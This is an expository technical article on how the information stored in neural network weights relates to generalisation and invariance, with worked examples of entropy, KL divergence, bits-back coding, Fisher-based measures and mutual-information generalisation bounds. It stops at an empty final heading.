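# Information in a model's weights: what it guarantees about generalisation and invariance

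## The claim and the quantities it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a collection of examples, the training set. Users want the network to do about as well on new examples as on the training set (generalisation). They also want its answers not to depend on features of the input that are irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting in a photograph (invariance).

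One line of theory ties both generalisation and invariance to a single quantity, the amount of information the trained weights contain about the training set. According to this theory, if the amount is small, the network must generalise, and its internal responses to a new input must discard irrelevant variation. But a network that can take in too little information about its examples cannot learn the task. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2018) combined these ideas into one argument, using parts that had existed separately for about twenty years.

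### The puzzle behind it

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of generalisation, is based on the capacity of a model class, which is roughly how well the functions a network could represent can fit arbitrary data. A class with too little capacity to fit noise is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck, so a good fit is evidence that the model will also do well on similar new data.

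Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this explanation fails for deep networks. They replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones and trained standard networks with their usual settings. The networks fit the random labels perfectly but could do no better than chance on test images. The same networks generalise well when trained on the real labels.

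The random-label experiment also rules out the reply that training only reaches a small, simple part of what the architecture can express, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the reachable class were simple, training error would stay close to test error even for random labels. Random labels force a high test error, so training error would also have been high, but it was near zero. The architecture, its size and the optimiser are the same in the runs with true and random labels, so none of them can account for the difference in generalisation.

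The weights from the two runs differ. To fit random labels, a network has to store them more or less one by one, whereas a rule that connects images to labels takes the same amount of space however many examples follow it. Measuring the information in the weights might therefore distinguish the two runs.

The puzzle is ten years old and still being studied. *Deep lifts* (2026), for instance, reports that even networks picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data, without an optimiser, can generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many recent explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation. Weight information does have such theorems, which is a large part of its appeal. The objection doesn't apply to these theorems because they either measure information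 against a distribution over weights that is fixed before seeing the data, or average over all possible training sets.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) measures uncertainty about Y, where p(y) is the probability that Y takes the value y. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2 = 0.693 nats, or one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325 nats, and a digit drawn from ten equally likely ones has log 10 = 2.30 nats. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known.

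The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q departs from a reference distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log [Q(w)/P(w)]

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, it is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the coins gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters. In this subject, P is usually a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and Q is a posterior, chosen after.

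Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Its value is the same if A and B are swapped. For example, if A is the toss of a fair coin and B is a report of the toss that is right nine times in ten, then H(B) = 0.693 nats and H(B|A) = 0.325 nats, so I(A;B) = 0.368 nats. This matches the KL divergence calculated earlier because mutual information is the average KL divergence of the distribution of B given A from the overall distribution of B.

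Let C be a second-hand report that repeats B correctly nine times in ten. C agrees with the original toss with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and I(A;C) is only 0.222 nats. In general, the data processing inequality states that if C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B), so processing B cannot restore information about A that B has lost. The rule applies to a training set, the weights and anything computed from the weights alone, and also to an input, the output of one layer and the output of the next.

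### A digit under random squares

One of Achille and Soatto's test cases was a set of handwritten digits, each covered with ten 4×4-pixel squares at random positions. The covered image is the input X, the digit is its label Y, and the arrangement of the squares is V. Suppose that all ten digits are equally common and that the squares never hide enough to make a digit ambiguous. The image then determines the label, so I(X;Y) = 2.30 nats.

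S is the training set of n examples (X_i, Y_i), and W is the network's weights. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on S. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of its training digits and 4% of new ones has a gap of three percentage points. A bad classifier can still have a small gap. For example, a program that always answers "seven" is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and new images, so its gap is near zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if the labels are so noisy that even the best possible rule errs 5% of the time, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least five points, however large the training set.

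A representation Z is anything computed from X, possibly with added randomness. In a network, it is usually the activations, which are the numbers a layer outputs. Z is sufficient if it keeps all the information X has about the label Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). A sufficient Z is minimal if no other sufficient representation carries less information about X.

A nuisance is a variable V that affects the input X but is independent of the label Y, so I(V;Y) = 0. The squares are a nuisance because their positions are random. Achille and Soatto consider it too weak to require only that V add no information about the label once the image is known, I(V;Y|X) = 0. When the image determines the label, every variable meets that condition, including the closed loops that distinguish an 8 from a 1. Achille and Soatto also prove that, for a discrete label, the input can always be written as a function of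 the label and some nuisance. For the digits, that nuisance would have to include the handwriting as well as the squares.

Z is invariant to V if I(Z;V) = 0, and more or less invariant as I(Z;V) is smaller or larger. Three made-up representations of the covered digit show how the properties come apart (all values in nats):

| What Z records | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;V) | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
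| The digit | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | sufficient, minimal, invariant |
| The digit, and one yes/no fact about the squares that holds for half of all images | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.69 | sufficient only |
| Whether the digit is odd or even | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | invariant, not sufficient |

### Two bottlenecks

Two objectives reward keeping the information that matters and dropping the rest. They look almost the same, and in both β is the penalty per nat of information.

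| | Activation bottleneck | Weight bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | H(Y∣Z) + β I(Z;X) | training loss + β I(W;S) |
| By choosing | how to turn an input X into a representation Z | how to turn a training set S into weights W |
| Information at a price | what the activations keep about a new input | what the weights keep about past examples |

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) is the origin of the activation bottleneck. It seeks the shortest code for a signal that preserves the signal's information about something else, as a transcript keeps the words of a recorded speech in far less space. The method minimises I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), where β multiplies the prediction term instead of the compression term. Since H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) and H(Y) is fixed, this is equivalent to the version in the table with β replaced by 1/β. A large β therefore favours prediction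 in the paper's notation but compression in the table.

The weight bottleneck goes back to Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights of a trained network, then the corrections that turn its outputs into the right ones. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Precise weights lengthen the message, so Hinton and van Camp proposed noisy weights described by a distribution Q. Sending these takes KL(Q‖P) nats when the sender and receiver have agreed on a prior P.

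They expected networks to generalise well if the weights hold much less information than the training outputs do. The labels of a thousand digit images contain about 2,300 nats. Weights that hold 10,000 nats could store every label, so a good fit is little evidence that the network will generalise. If a network fits the labels with only 200 nats in its weights, it must be using some regularity in the data.

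That was an expectation about generalisation, not a proof. McAllester (1999) proved the kind of theorem it needed in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. McAllester's guarantees hold for any prior over any space of hypotheses, provided the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Later bounds in this family contain the same KL(Q‖P) as the message length. The Shannon quantity I(W;S) is the average of KL(Q‖P) over training sets when P is the overall distribution of trained weights. Any other fixed P gives an average at least as large. There are several rival measures of weight information, and they do not always agree.

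Training can act on only the weight bottleneck, which concerns the available training set. The activation bottleneck concerns the labels of future inputs, which is why Soatto and Achille (2019) called it "wishful thinking" in their lecture *The Emergence Theory of Representation Learning*. The weight bottleneck's penalty is still hard to compute exactly because I(W;S) depends on all the training sets that might have occurred, so practitioners use KL(Q‖P) with a convenient prior instead. The theory has to show that penalising information in the weights about past data produces a compressed, invariant representation of future data.

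### The argument in four links

The joined argument runs as follows.

1. Little weight information means a small generalisation gap.
2. Little weight information means that the activations carry little information about the input.
3. A sufficient representation that carries little information about the input is invariant to nuisances.
4. Training can reach weights with little information without losing the fit to the data.

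The guarantee about test error depends only on the first and last of these. The guarantee about invariance also depends on the other two, so it could fail even if the guarantee about test error holds.

For the generalisation gap, Achille and Soatto rely on a PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds the test error by a multiple of the average training loss plus a penalty proportional to KL(Q‖P)/n. The bound is useful only if the penalty is small. The prior in their model is improper (its total probability is infinite), so the divergence is defined only up to an additive constant. They acknowledge that this makes the bound on test error vacuous.

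The step from weights to activations is the most original part. The paper considers one layer, Z = WX, whose weights carry multiplicative random noise. More noise means less information in the weights and a noisier Z. Under some assumptions, including uncorrelated input components and roughly Gaussian activations, the paper gives upper and lower bounds on the sum of I(Z;X) and a measure of dependence among the components of Z. Both bounds increase with the information in the weights. For several layers it gives only an upper bound, which may be loose.

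The step from compression to invariance is a short inequality. If Z is sufficient and V influences Z only through the input, then

I(Z;V) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The representation in the table that records the digit and one fact about the squares meets the bound exactly, because the difference, log 20 − log 10 = log 2 = 0.69 nats, is all information about the squares.

Ordinary training includes no explicit penalty on weight information, so it might not find such weights. Achille and Soatto argue that SGD penalises this information implicitly because it tends to settle in flat minima, where the loss hardly changes when the weights move a little, so imprecise weights do nearly as well as exact ones. They bound the weight information by the curvature of the loss at such a minimum, but describe part of the evidence that SGD has this tendency as indirect. The implicit penalty is limited in any case,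 because SGD also trained the random-label networks, whose weights had to take in information in proportion to the number of examples to fit their labels.

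## What it means for weights to contain information

Each step of the argument refers to the information in a network's weights, but researchers use that phrase for several quantities: the Shannon information I(W;S), the divergence KL(Q‖P), a measure of the curvature of the loss, and the length of a code for the weights. These are closely related, but a theorem about one doesn't automatically hold for another, and only some of them are practical to calculate for a real network.

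### One training set or all of them

The Shannon information I(W;S) describes a training procedure and not any particular network. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and training a network on each. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so each training set S leads to a distribution Q_S over final weights. Let Q̄ be the average of these distributions over all training sets. Then

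I(W;S) = E_S[KL(Q_S‖Q̄)],

but Q̄ is out of reach for a real network, because it depends on training sets that nobody collected.

The divergence KL(Q‖P) needs only one training set, plus a prior P that the researcher picks. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, built a general definition on it. For a given P, they look for the Q that minimises

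E_{w∼Q}[L_S(w)] + β KL(Q‖P),

where L_S is the total loss over the training set. The KL term at the minimum is the information in the weights at level β. With a larger β, the best Q is more spread out and fits the data less exactly. They call P and Q the "pre-distribution" and "post-distribution" because neither has to be Bayesian. Q can be imaginary noise around the weights of a finished network.

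The prior that gives the lowest KL on average is Q̄. To see why, take any P and write

log [Q_S(w)/P(w)] = log [Q_S(w)/Q̄(w)] + log [Q̄(w)/P(w)].

Now average both sides, first over weights w from Q_S and then over training sets. The left side becomes E_S[KL(Q_S‖P)], and the first term on the right becomes I(W;S). The last term depends on S only through the choice of w. Over all training sets, w has the distribution Q̄, so this term becomes KL(Q̄‖P). Therefore

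E_S[KL(Q_S‖P)] = I(W;S) + KL(Q̄‖P).

The last term is zero if P = Q̄ and positive otherwise. The average KL therefore equals I(W;S) under the best prior, Q̄, and overestimates it under every other prior.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely training sets, A and B, and a single weight that is either 0 or 1. Training on A gives 1 with probability 0.9, and training on B gives 1 with probability 0.1. Q̄ therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and I(W;S) is 0.368 nats. A researcher who expects A might choose a prior P that gives 1 with probability 0.9. The divergence from P is zero for A and 1.758 nats for B, so the average is 0.879 nats. This equals I(W;S) plus the 0.511 nats by which Q̄ diverges from P.

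The network may still have learned from A even though the value for A is zero, because anyone who has seen the data can set P = Q and get zero. The value is meaningful only if the prior was chosen before seeing the data. Hinton and van Camp broke this rule in 1993 by fitting the prior to the weights during training, and admitted that it was "a funny kind of prior". They ignored the bits needed to describe it to the receiver.

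### Why noisy weights are cheap to send

The description length of a model is the number of bits in a code from which a receiver can rebuild the model exactly. A million weights in 32-bit format take up 32 million bits, or 22 million nats. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) point out in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that description length is an upper bound on the mutual information between the weights and the training set, since the weights can't contain more information than their code does. The bound is crude because many of the digits have no effect on what the network does.

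Hinton and van Camp found a way to avoid counting those digits toward the message length, called the "bits-back" argument. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing this kind of coding in 1990. The argument goes as follows for a single weight.

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value w from Q, to within a fine tolerance t. Coding w with the shared prior costs −log t − log P(w) nats, which is a lot because t is tiny.
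2. The sender transmits the corrections to the network's outputs. The receiver, who has the inputs, now also has all the correct outputs.
3. The receiver runs the same learning algorithm on the same data and obtains Q. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used.
4. Those bits, −log t − log Q(w) nats of them, could have been any other message that the sender wanted to deliver. They have come free with the weights, so their length comes off the bill.

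The tolerance t cancels, and the average net code length is KL(Q‖P). Suppose P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. With t = 0.001, sending the weight takes 7.96 nats on average and the receiver recovers 6.02 nats, so the net length is 1.93 nats. A tolerance ten times finer adds 2.30 nats to both figures, which leaves the net length unchanged. Doubling Q's standard deviation reduces the net length to 1.25 nats but makes the outputs less accurate.

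With β = 1, the objective of Achille and colleagues is the total length of a message containing the weights and the corrections. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) calls this encoding the variational code, and reports that the networks with the shortest codes seem to be smaller than those people usually train.

The sender gets bits back only if the receiver also has the correct outputs. Someone who only wants to store a network has no training data with which to rerun the training. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) avoids this problem by giving the sender and receiver the same random number generator, which produces a long list of candidate weights from P. The sender picks a candidate that is likely under Q and transmits only its position in the list. If the list has e^KL entries, the position takes KL nats.

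They also cite a theorem by Harsha and colleagues that the best possible scheme of this kind has an average message length between I(W;S) and I(W;S) + 2 log(I(W;S) + 1) plus a constant. So for noisy weights, description length and Shannon information are nearly equal in principle. In practice, the scheme is limited by the length of the list, which needs about seven entries for the single weight above but about 10^87 for a network with 200 nats.

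A model that gives a short message doesn't always predict well. Hinton and van Camp used their method to train a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules, to predict how effective each one was. On 420 new molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of guessing the average, compared with 0.967 for the same network without noise or a penalty and 0.317 with a simple penalty on large weights. But the shortest total message they found belonged to a network that ignored the molecule and always predicted the average. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for either the principle or their way of coding weights. With only 105 outputs to transmit, better predictions shortened the message by less than the weights added to it under that code.

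### Curvature and the Gaussian formula

How much noise can a weight bear? With Gaussian P and Q, the answer has a formula. Let P have mean zero and variance τ² for each of k weights, and let Q be centred on the trained weights w* with covariance Σ. If w* is a local minimum of the loss and the noise is small, the noise raises the expected loss by ½ tr(HΣ). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_S, which measures how sharply the loss curves, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The divergence between the two Gaussians is

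KL(Q‖P) = ½ [‖w*‖²/τ² + tr(Σ)/τ² + k log τ² − log|Σ| − k],

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The terms of the objective that depend on Σ are therefore

½ tr(HΣ) + (β/2) [tr(Σ)/τ² − log|Σ|].

Their derivative with respect to Σ is ½H + (β/2τ²)I − (β/2)Σ⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Setting this to zero gives the optimal noise:

Σ* = β (H + (β/τ²) I)⁻¹.

Putting Σ* back into the divergence gives the information in the weights:

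KL(Q‖P) = ½ log|H + (β/τ²) I| + (k/2) log(τ²/β) − k/2 + (‖w*‖² + tr Σ*)/(2τ²).

(Achille and colleagues have β/2 where β stands here, because they leave out the ½ when they expand the loss, and they print −k for −k/2.)

For a single weight with w* = 0.5, τ = β = 1 and a curvature of 99, the best noise has variance 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. This is the weight from the bits-back example, and it contains 1.93 nats of information. If the curvature is 9,999, the noise's standard deviation must be ten times smaller, and the weight contains 4.23 nats. If the curvature is zero, the noise spreads as widely as the prior and only the ‖w*‖² term remains, which contributes 0.125 nats.

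The Hessian H can have negative eigenvalues if training hasn't reached a minimum, so Achille and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information matrix F. F is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p_w(Y|X) with respect to the weights, X is drawn from the data and Y is drawn from the network's predictions. F has no negative eigenvalues and can be computed without the true labels. When the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, H is approximately nF.

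F has k² entries, so computing its determinant is practical only for small networks. Achille and colleagues found that the log-determinant for a three-layer network trained to separate points in a plane rose as the boundary between the classes grew more complicated. They used the trace of F for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with millions of weights, because the trace is easier to estimate, though it is not the quantity in the formula. The trace was smaller when they trained on fewer of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. We would expect both results if F tracks how much there is to learn.

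| Measure | What it requires | Can anyone compute it for one trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, I(W;S) | the distribution of training sets, and of final weights for each | no, except in toy models |
| Divergence, KL(Q‖P) | one training set, a prior chosen beforehand, a choice of Q | yes, if P and Q are simple |
| Gaussian or Fisher form | the trained weights, some inputs, and values for τ and β | yes for small networks, approximately for large ones |
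| Description length | the weights and an agreed code | yes for a given code, but not for the best one |

*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019), an earlier paper by Achille, Soatto and other colleagues, gives one definition that reduces to the Shannon or Fisher form depending on the choice of P and Q. Another choice yields the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. No algorithm can compute this length in general.

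### Four nats or four thousand

Achille and colleagues compared the Shannon and Gaussian measures using a model simple enough to train on very many datasets. Each dataset held 100 random numbers with variance 1 around a mean μ, which was chosen at random between −1 and 1. The model had to estimate μ. Its prediction was a fixed function of its weight. The function took the same value at several values of the weight, and was steep at some and flat at others, so the model had equivalent minima of different sharpness, as deep networks do.

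In one experiment, a model was trained with SGD on many datasets. Gaussian noise with variance 1/F was placed around each final weight, and the resulting distributions were averaged to get Q̄. The Shannon information was about 4 nats. The Gaussian measure, with the best Gaussian prior, gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats. Both measures fell with smaller training batches.

No prior can bring the average KL below I(W;S), so the direction of the gap is certain, but its size is harder to accept. The paper describes the example as one-dimensional, and for a single weight the average KL under the best Gaussian prior equals the average of log(τ/σ), where τ and σ are the standard deviations of the prior and the noise. Reaching 4,000 nats would take noise e^4000 times narrower than the prior. So the thousandfold ratio is weak evidence of how loose the Gaussian measure usually is.

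The Gaussian formula can give a very loose bound. If an algorithm ignores its training set, it might always return the same weights, at a point where the loss curves sharply. Those weights don't depend on the data, even after noise is added, so I(W;S) = 0, but the formula still gives a large value because of the curvature. Shannon information depends on both the curvature and how far the final weights move when the training set changes, and Achille and colleagues derive an approximation that includes both.

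One illustration uses a network that already recognised the digits 2 to 9 and then learned to tell 0 from 1. Two training runs started from the same weights and differed in one training image. Their final weights were close together compared with the distance over which the loss curved appreciably, so the weights seemed to hold little information about that image. The illustration covers only one swap and shows only a two-dimensional slice of the weights.

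### Information about the source and about the sample

A large I(W;S) isn't bad in itself, because what matters is whether the information would also hold for new data. Let θ stand for the unknown settings of the process that generates the data. Training sees θ only through S, so once S is known, θ tells nothing more about W, and I(W;θ|S) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of writing what S and θ together reveal about W:

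I(W;S) + I(W;θ|S) = I(W;θ) + I(W;S|θ).

The second term on the left is zero, so

I(W;S) = I(W;θ) + I(W;S|θ).

The first part is about the process, and the second is about this sample only. Brown and colleagues explain the second part by imagining an observer who knows the process perfectly but has never seen the training set. I(W;S|θ) is the information that observer would still gain from the weights.

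Suppose a coin's probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and S is 100 tosses. If W records every toss, it holds at most 0.693 nats about the bias and 32.5 nats about this particular sequence. If W records only whether heads outnumbered tails, it holds almost exactly 0.693 nats about the bias and almost nothing else, and it predicts new tosses just as well. More tosses add information to the full record, but its information about the bias never exceeds 0.693 nats. For networks, Achille and Soatto note that the information the weights hold about θ can't exceed its entropy, H(θ).

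They also show how memorisation lowers the training loss. The expected cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the sum of three terms minus I(labels; W | inputs, θ). The three terms are the unavoidable uncertainty of the labels, the information about θ that the weights have missed, and the network's failure to use what its weights hold. None of these can be negative, so if the labels are fair coin tosses, for example, a network can reach zero loss only by storing 0.693 nats for each label.

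This split shows that some of the toy model's 4 nats must be memorisation. A hundred numbers drawn from a distribution with variance 1 determine its mean to within about 0.1, which amounts to roughly 1.6 nats when the mean lies between −1 and 1. At least about 2.4 of the 4 nats are therefore about the particular sample.

In *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression*, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2022) calculated the process information and the sample-specific information exactly for a model that fits a linear rule to noisy data. They compared training sets of different sizes, keeping the share of available process information that the model captured fixed. The sample-specific information grew with the number of examples until there were about as many examples as parameters, then fell. Extra examples repeat information about the rule, which makes the rule easier to separate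 from the noise.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) also start from this split in *How much do language models memorize?*. They call I(W;S|θ) unintended memorisation and the rest of I(W;S), which equals I(W;θ), generalisation or intended memorisation. These quantities are averages over random datasets, so to get a figure for one finished model and one piece of text, they use code lengths instead. A model that gives a text probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the true process. If the reference needs 100 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the trained model does no better than the reference, the figure is zero.

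For random strings, the true process is known, so the reference is exact. They used this to estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for small GPT-style models. For ordinary text, their reference is another language model trained on much more data. The estimate is then only as good as that model, because a general pattern that the reference model has not learned will count as memorisation.

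### Cases that strain the definitions

If the data and the weights are continuous and the training algorithm is deterministic, I(W;S) is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for the input and output of a network, and the same proof applies to a training set S and weights W. We can divide the possible weights into m equally likely regions. S determines W and therefore its region, so I(W;S) is at least log m nats, and m can be arbitrarily large.

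Determinism alone doesn't make I(W;S) infinite. *GILBO* (2018) gives the example of a function that returns only the sign of a number between −1 and 1, which carries one bit, and notes that rounding such a number to 32-bit format leaves at most 26 bits. So I(W;S) is finite on a real computer, but it may still be useless. If every training set leads to weights that differ in their last digits, W identifies S completely and I(W;S) equals the entropy of the whole training set, even if those digits affect no predictions.

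Ngampruetikorn and Schwab's linear model shows how the information in weights can become infinite. They add noise to ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the weights' information about the true rule approaches a finite limit, the amount available in the data, while their information about the sample grows without bound. Ridge regression without noise is a sound method, so infinite information in the weights is not a sign that a model will fail on new data.

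Once training ends, there is one set of weights rather than a distribution over them, so every usable measure of their information depends on something a person chooses, whether imaginary noise, a code or a reference model. Achille and colleagues argue that the value matters less than how it changes with β. That is reasonable for comparing networks, but a bound on test error needs the value itself, computed with a P that doesn't depend on the data.

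Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output the same. A layer with 100 units has 100! such orderings, and a Gaussian around one of them uses up to log(100!) ≈ 364 nats to specify which. Bits-back coding can recover this kind of waste. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) considers a network whose output stays the same under any rotation of its weights. The sender transmits a randomly rotated copy, and the receiver works out the rotation and recovers the random bits that chose it. The net message length includes only the information that distinguishes the network from others that behave differently.

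Curvature can't handle the general case. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the classical theory of description length assumes that different weights always give different models, which is false for neural networks. They base the code on volume instead, so a model gets a short code if a large region of weight space gives nearly the same predictions. As the tolerated error ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the "learning coefficient". With two weights, λ = 1 if the error grows as w₁² + w₂², but λ = ½ if it grows only as w₁², because the second weight is redundant.

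They prove that the extra length needed to send n examples with such a code is λ log n, minus a smaller log log n term in some cases, plus a term that stays bounded. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with k weights has λ = k/2. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true process exactly. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so they estimated it for the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with larger estimates tended to be harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing the weights with fewer bits, the relation was close to a straight line over much of training.

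Achille and Soatto's 2018 model uses a log-uniform prior, P(w) = c/|w|, which treats every scale of weight alike and has infinite total probability. With multiplicative noise of log-variance α_i on each weight, the information is −½ Σ log α_i + C, where C is an arbitrary constant that they set to zero. This choice doesn't affect training, because a constant doesn't move the minimum, or comparisons between two networks of the same shape. But with C = 0, a weight with α = 0.01 holds 2.30 nats and a weight with α = 4 holds −0.69, although a true KL divergence can't be negative.

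Setting a smallest and a largest weight for the prior fixes C. It is about 1.21 nats per weight for positive weights between 10⁻⁶ and 1, and about 1.90 for weights between 10⁻¹² and 1. In a network with a million weights, lowering the limit from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² increases the total by about 690,000 nats.

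## How mutual information bounds the generalisation gap

A short proof links the information in a model's weights to its test error when that information is measured as the Shannon information I(W;S). The idea came from statistics. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) imagine a scientist who measures the activity of 2,000 genes in blood samples from 1,000 people in a weight-loss study, then reports the gene that correlates best with weight change. The correlation will probably be weaker in a new group of people, because picking the best gene favours genes whose correlations were inflated by chance in the first group.

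They prove that this bias is small if the choice depends little on the noise. Let φ be the list of all the estimates the scientist could report, and T the position of the one she picks. If the errors of each estimate are no more spread out than a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average bias is at most σ√(2I(T;φ)). If she picks a gene before seeing any data, I(T;φ) = 0 and there is no bias. If she picks the largest of m independent Gaussian estimates whose true values are all zero, I(T;φ) = log m, because each is equally likely to be the largest. For m = 1,000 the bound is 3.72σ and the actual bias is 3.24σ, and their ratio approaches 1 as m grows.

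Training a network is a similar choice, among settings of the weights instead of genes. The training loss of each setting is an estimate of its loss on new data, and training picks a setting whose estimate is low. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to learning algorithms, including those with infinitely many possible weights:

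|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S)/n).

The expectation covers all the training sets that might have occurred and the randomness of training.

### The derivation

Let L(w) be the expected loss of the weights w on a new example, and L̂(w,S) their average loss on the training set S. The generalisation gap is g(w,S) = L(w) − L̂(w,S).

1. Imagine a second training set S′ from the same source, which had no part in training. For any fixed w, the average of L̂(w,S′) over S′ is L(w), provided that training examples and new examples come from the same distribution. W does not depend on S′, so the expected value of g(W,S′) is zero. The pairs (W,S) and (W,S′) differ only in that W depends on S.
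2. An inequality by Donsker and Varadhan relates averages under two distributions. For any distributions P and Q and any function f for which E_Q[e^f] is finite, E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f]. To prove it, multiply Q by e^f and rescale the result so that it sums to one. The divergence of P from this new distribution is KL(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + log E_Q[e^f], and a divergence is never negative.
3. Take P to be the distribution of (W,S), Q the distribution of (W,S′), and f = λg, where λ is any positive number. KL(P‖Q) is then the mutual information I(W;S), so λE[g(W,S)] ≤ I(W;S) + log E[e^{λg(W,S′)}].
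4. The last term measures how far training loss strays from expected loss by luck alone. Assume that for every w the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that log E[e^{λ(ℓ − E[ℓ])}] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, where ℓ is the loss on a random example. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the n examples are independent, averaging over them divides σ² by n, and the last term is at most λ²σ²/(2n).
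5. Dividing by λ gives E[g(W,S)] ≤ I(W;S)/λ + λσ²/(2n). The first term falls with λ and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2n I(W;S))/σ. This value gives √(2σ² I(W;S)/n). Repeating the argument with negative λ gives the same limit for a negative gap.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, as the error rate does, the assumption in step 4 holds with σ = ½ for any data, and the bound becomes √(I(W;S)/(2n)). Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the assumption may fail or be hard to check for that loss.

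*Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough guide to results of this kind, points out that mutual information appears in the bound only because of the inequality used in step 2. Other inequalities give bounds that use other measures of dependence, such as total variation. So the theorem is not evidence that Shannon information is the only right measure of what weights hold.

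### Numbers for 50,000 examples

The table applies the bound to error rates with n = 50,000. Its last column shows a tighter bound for networks that make no training errors.

| Information in the weights | I(W;S) in nats | Limit on the gap, √(I/2n) | Limit on test error with zero training error, 1 − e^(−I/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Moderate | 500 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
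| 50,000 random yes/no labels | 34,657 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 random ten-class labels | 115,129 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Every digit of a million 32-bit weights | 22 million | 14.9 | 1.00 |

If the weights contain 500 nats of information about the training set, the generalisation gap is at most seven percentage points. Halving this bound requires a quarter of the information or four times the data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that, because mutual information is symmetric, 500 nats is also the average amount saved when encoding the training set for a receiver who already has the weights.

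If the weights store all 50,000 ten-class labels, the bound on the generalisation gap exceeds 1, so it is vacuous. The bound tightens with more data only if I(W;S) grows more slowly than n.

The last column follows from a different choice of f in step 3. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hellström and colleagues show that d(L̂‖L) ≤ I(W;S)/n. Here L̂ and L are the expected training and test losses, and d is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with those probabilities. If L̂ = 0, the left side is −log(1 − L), which gives the formula in the table. They also give a simpler, looser version, L ≤ 2I(W;S)/n.

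With random labels this limit is exact. A network that has stored ten-class random labels, and nothing else, can only guess on new images, so it is wrong 90% of the time, and the formula gives 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. With yes/no labels, the error rate and the limit are both 50%. So the theorem can't be improved without more assumptions. It also fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose random-label networks had to store at least log 10 nats per example, just enough for the bound to allow the test error they found. For the networks with true labels, the theorem shows only that a small I(W;S) would be enough to guarantee a small generalisation gap, and nobody can compute I(W;S) for them.

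### One training set instead of the average

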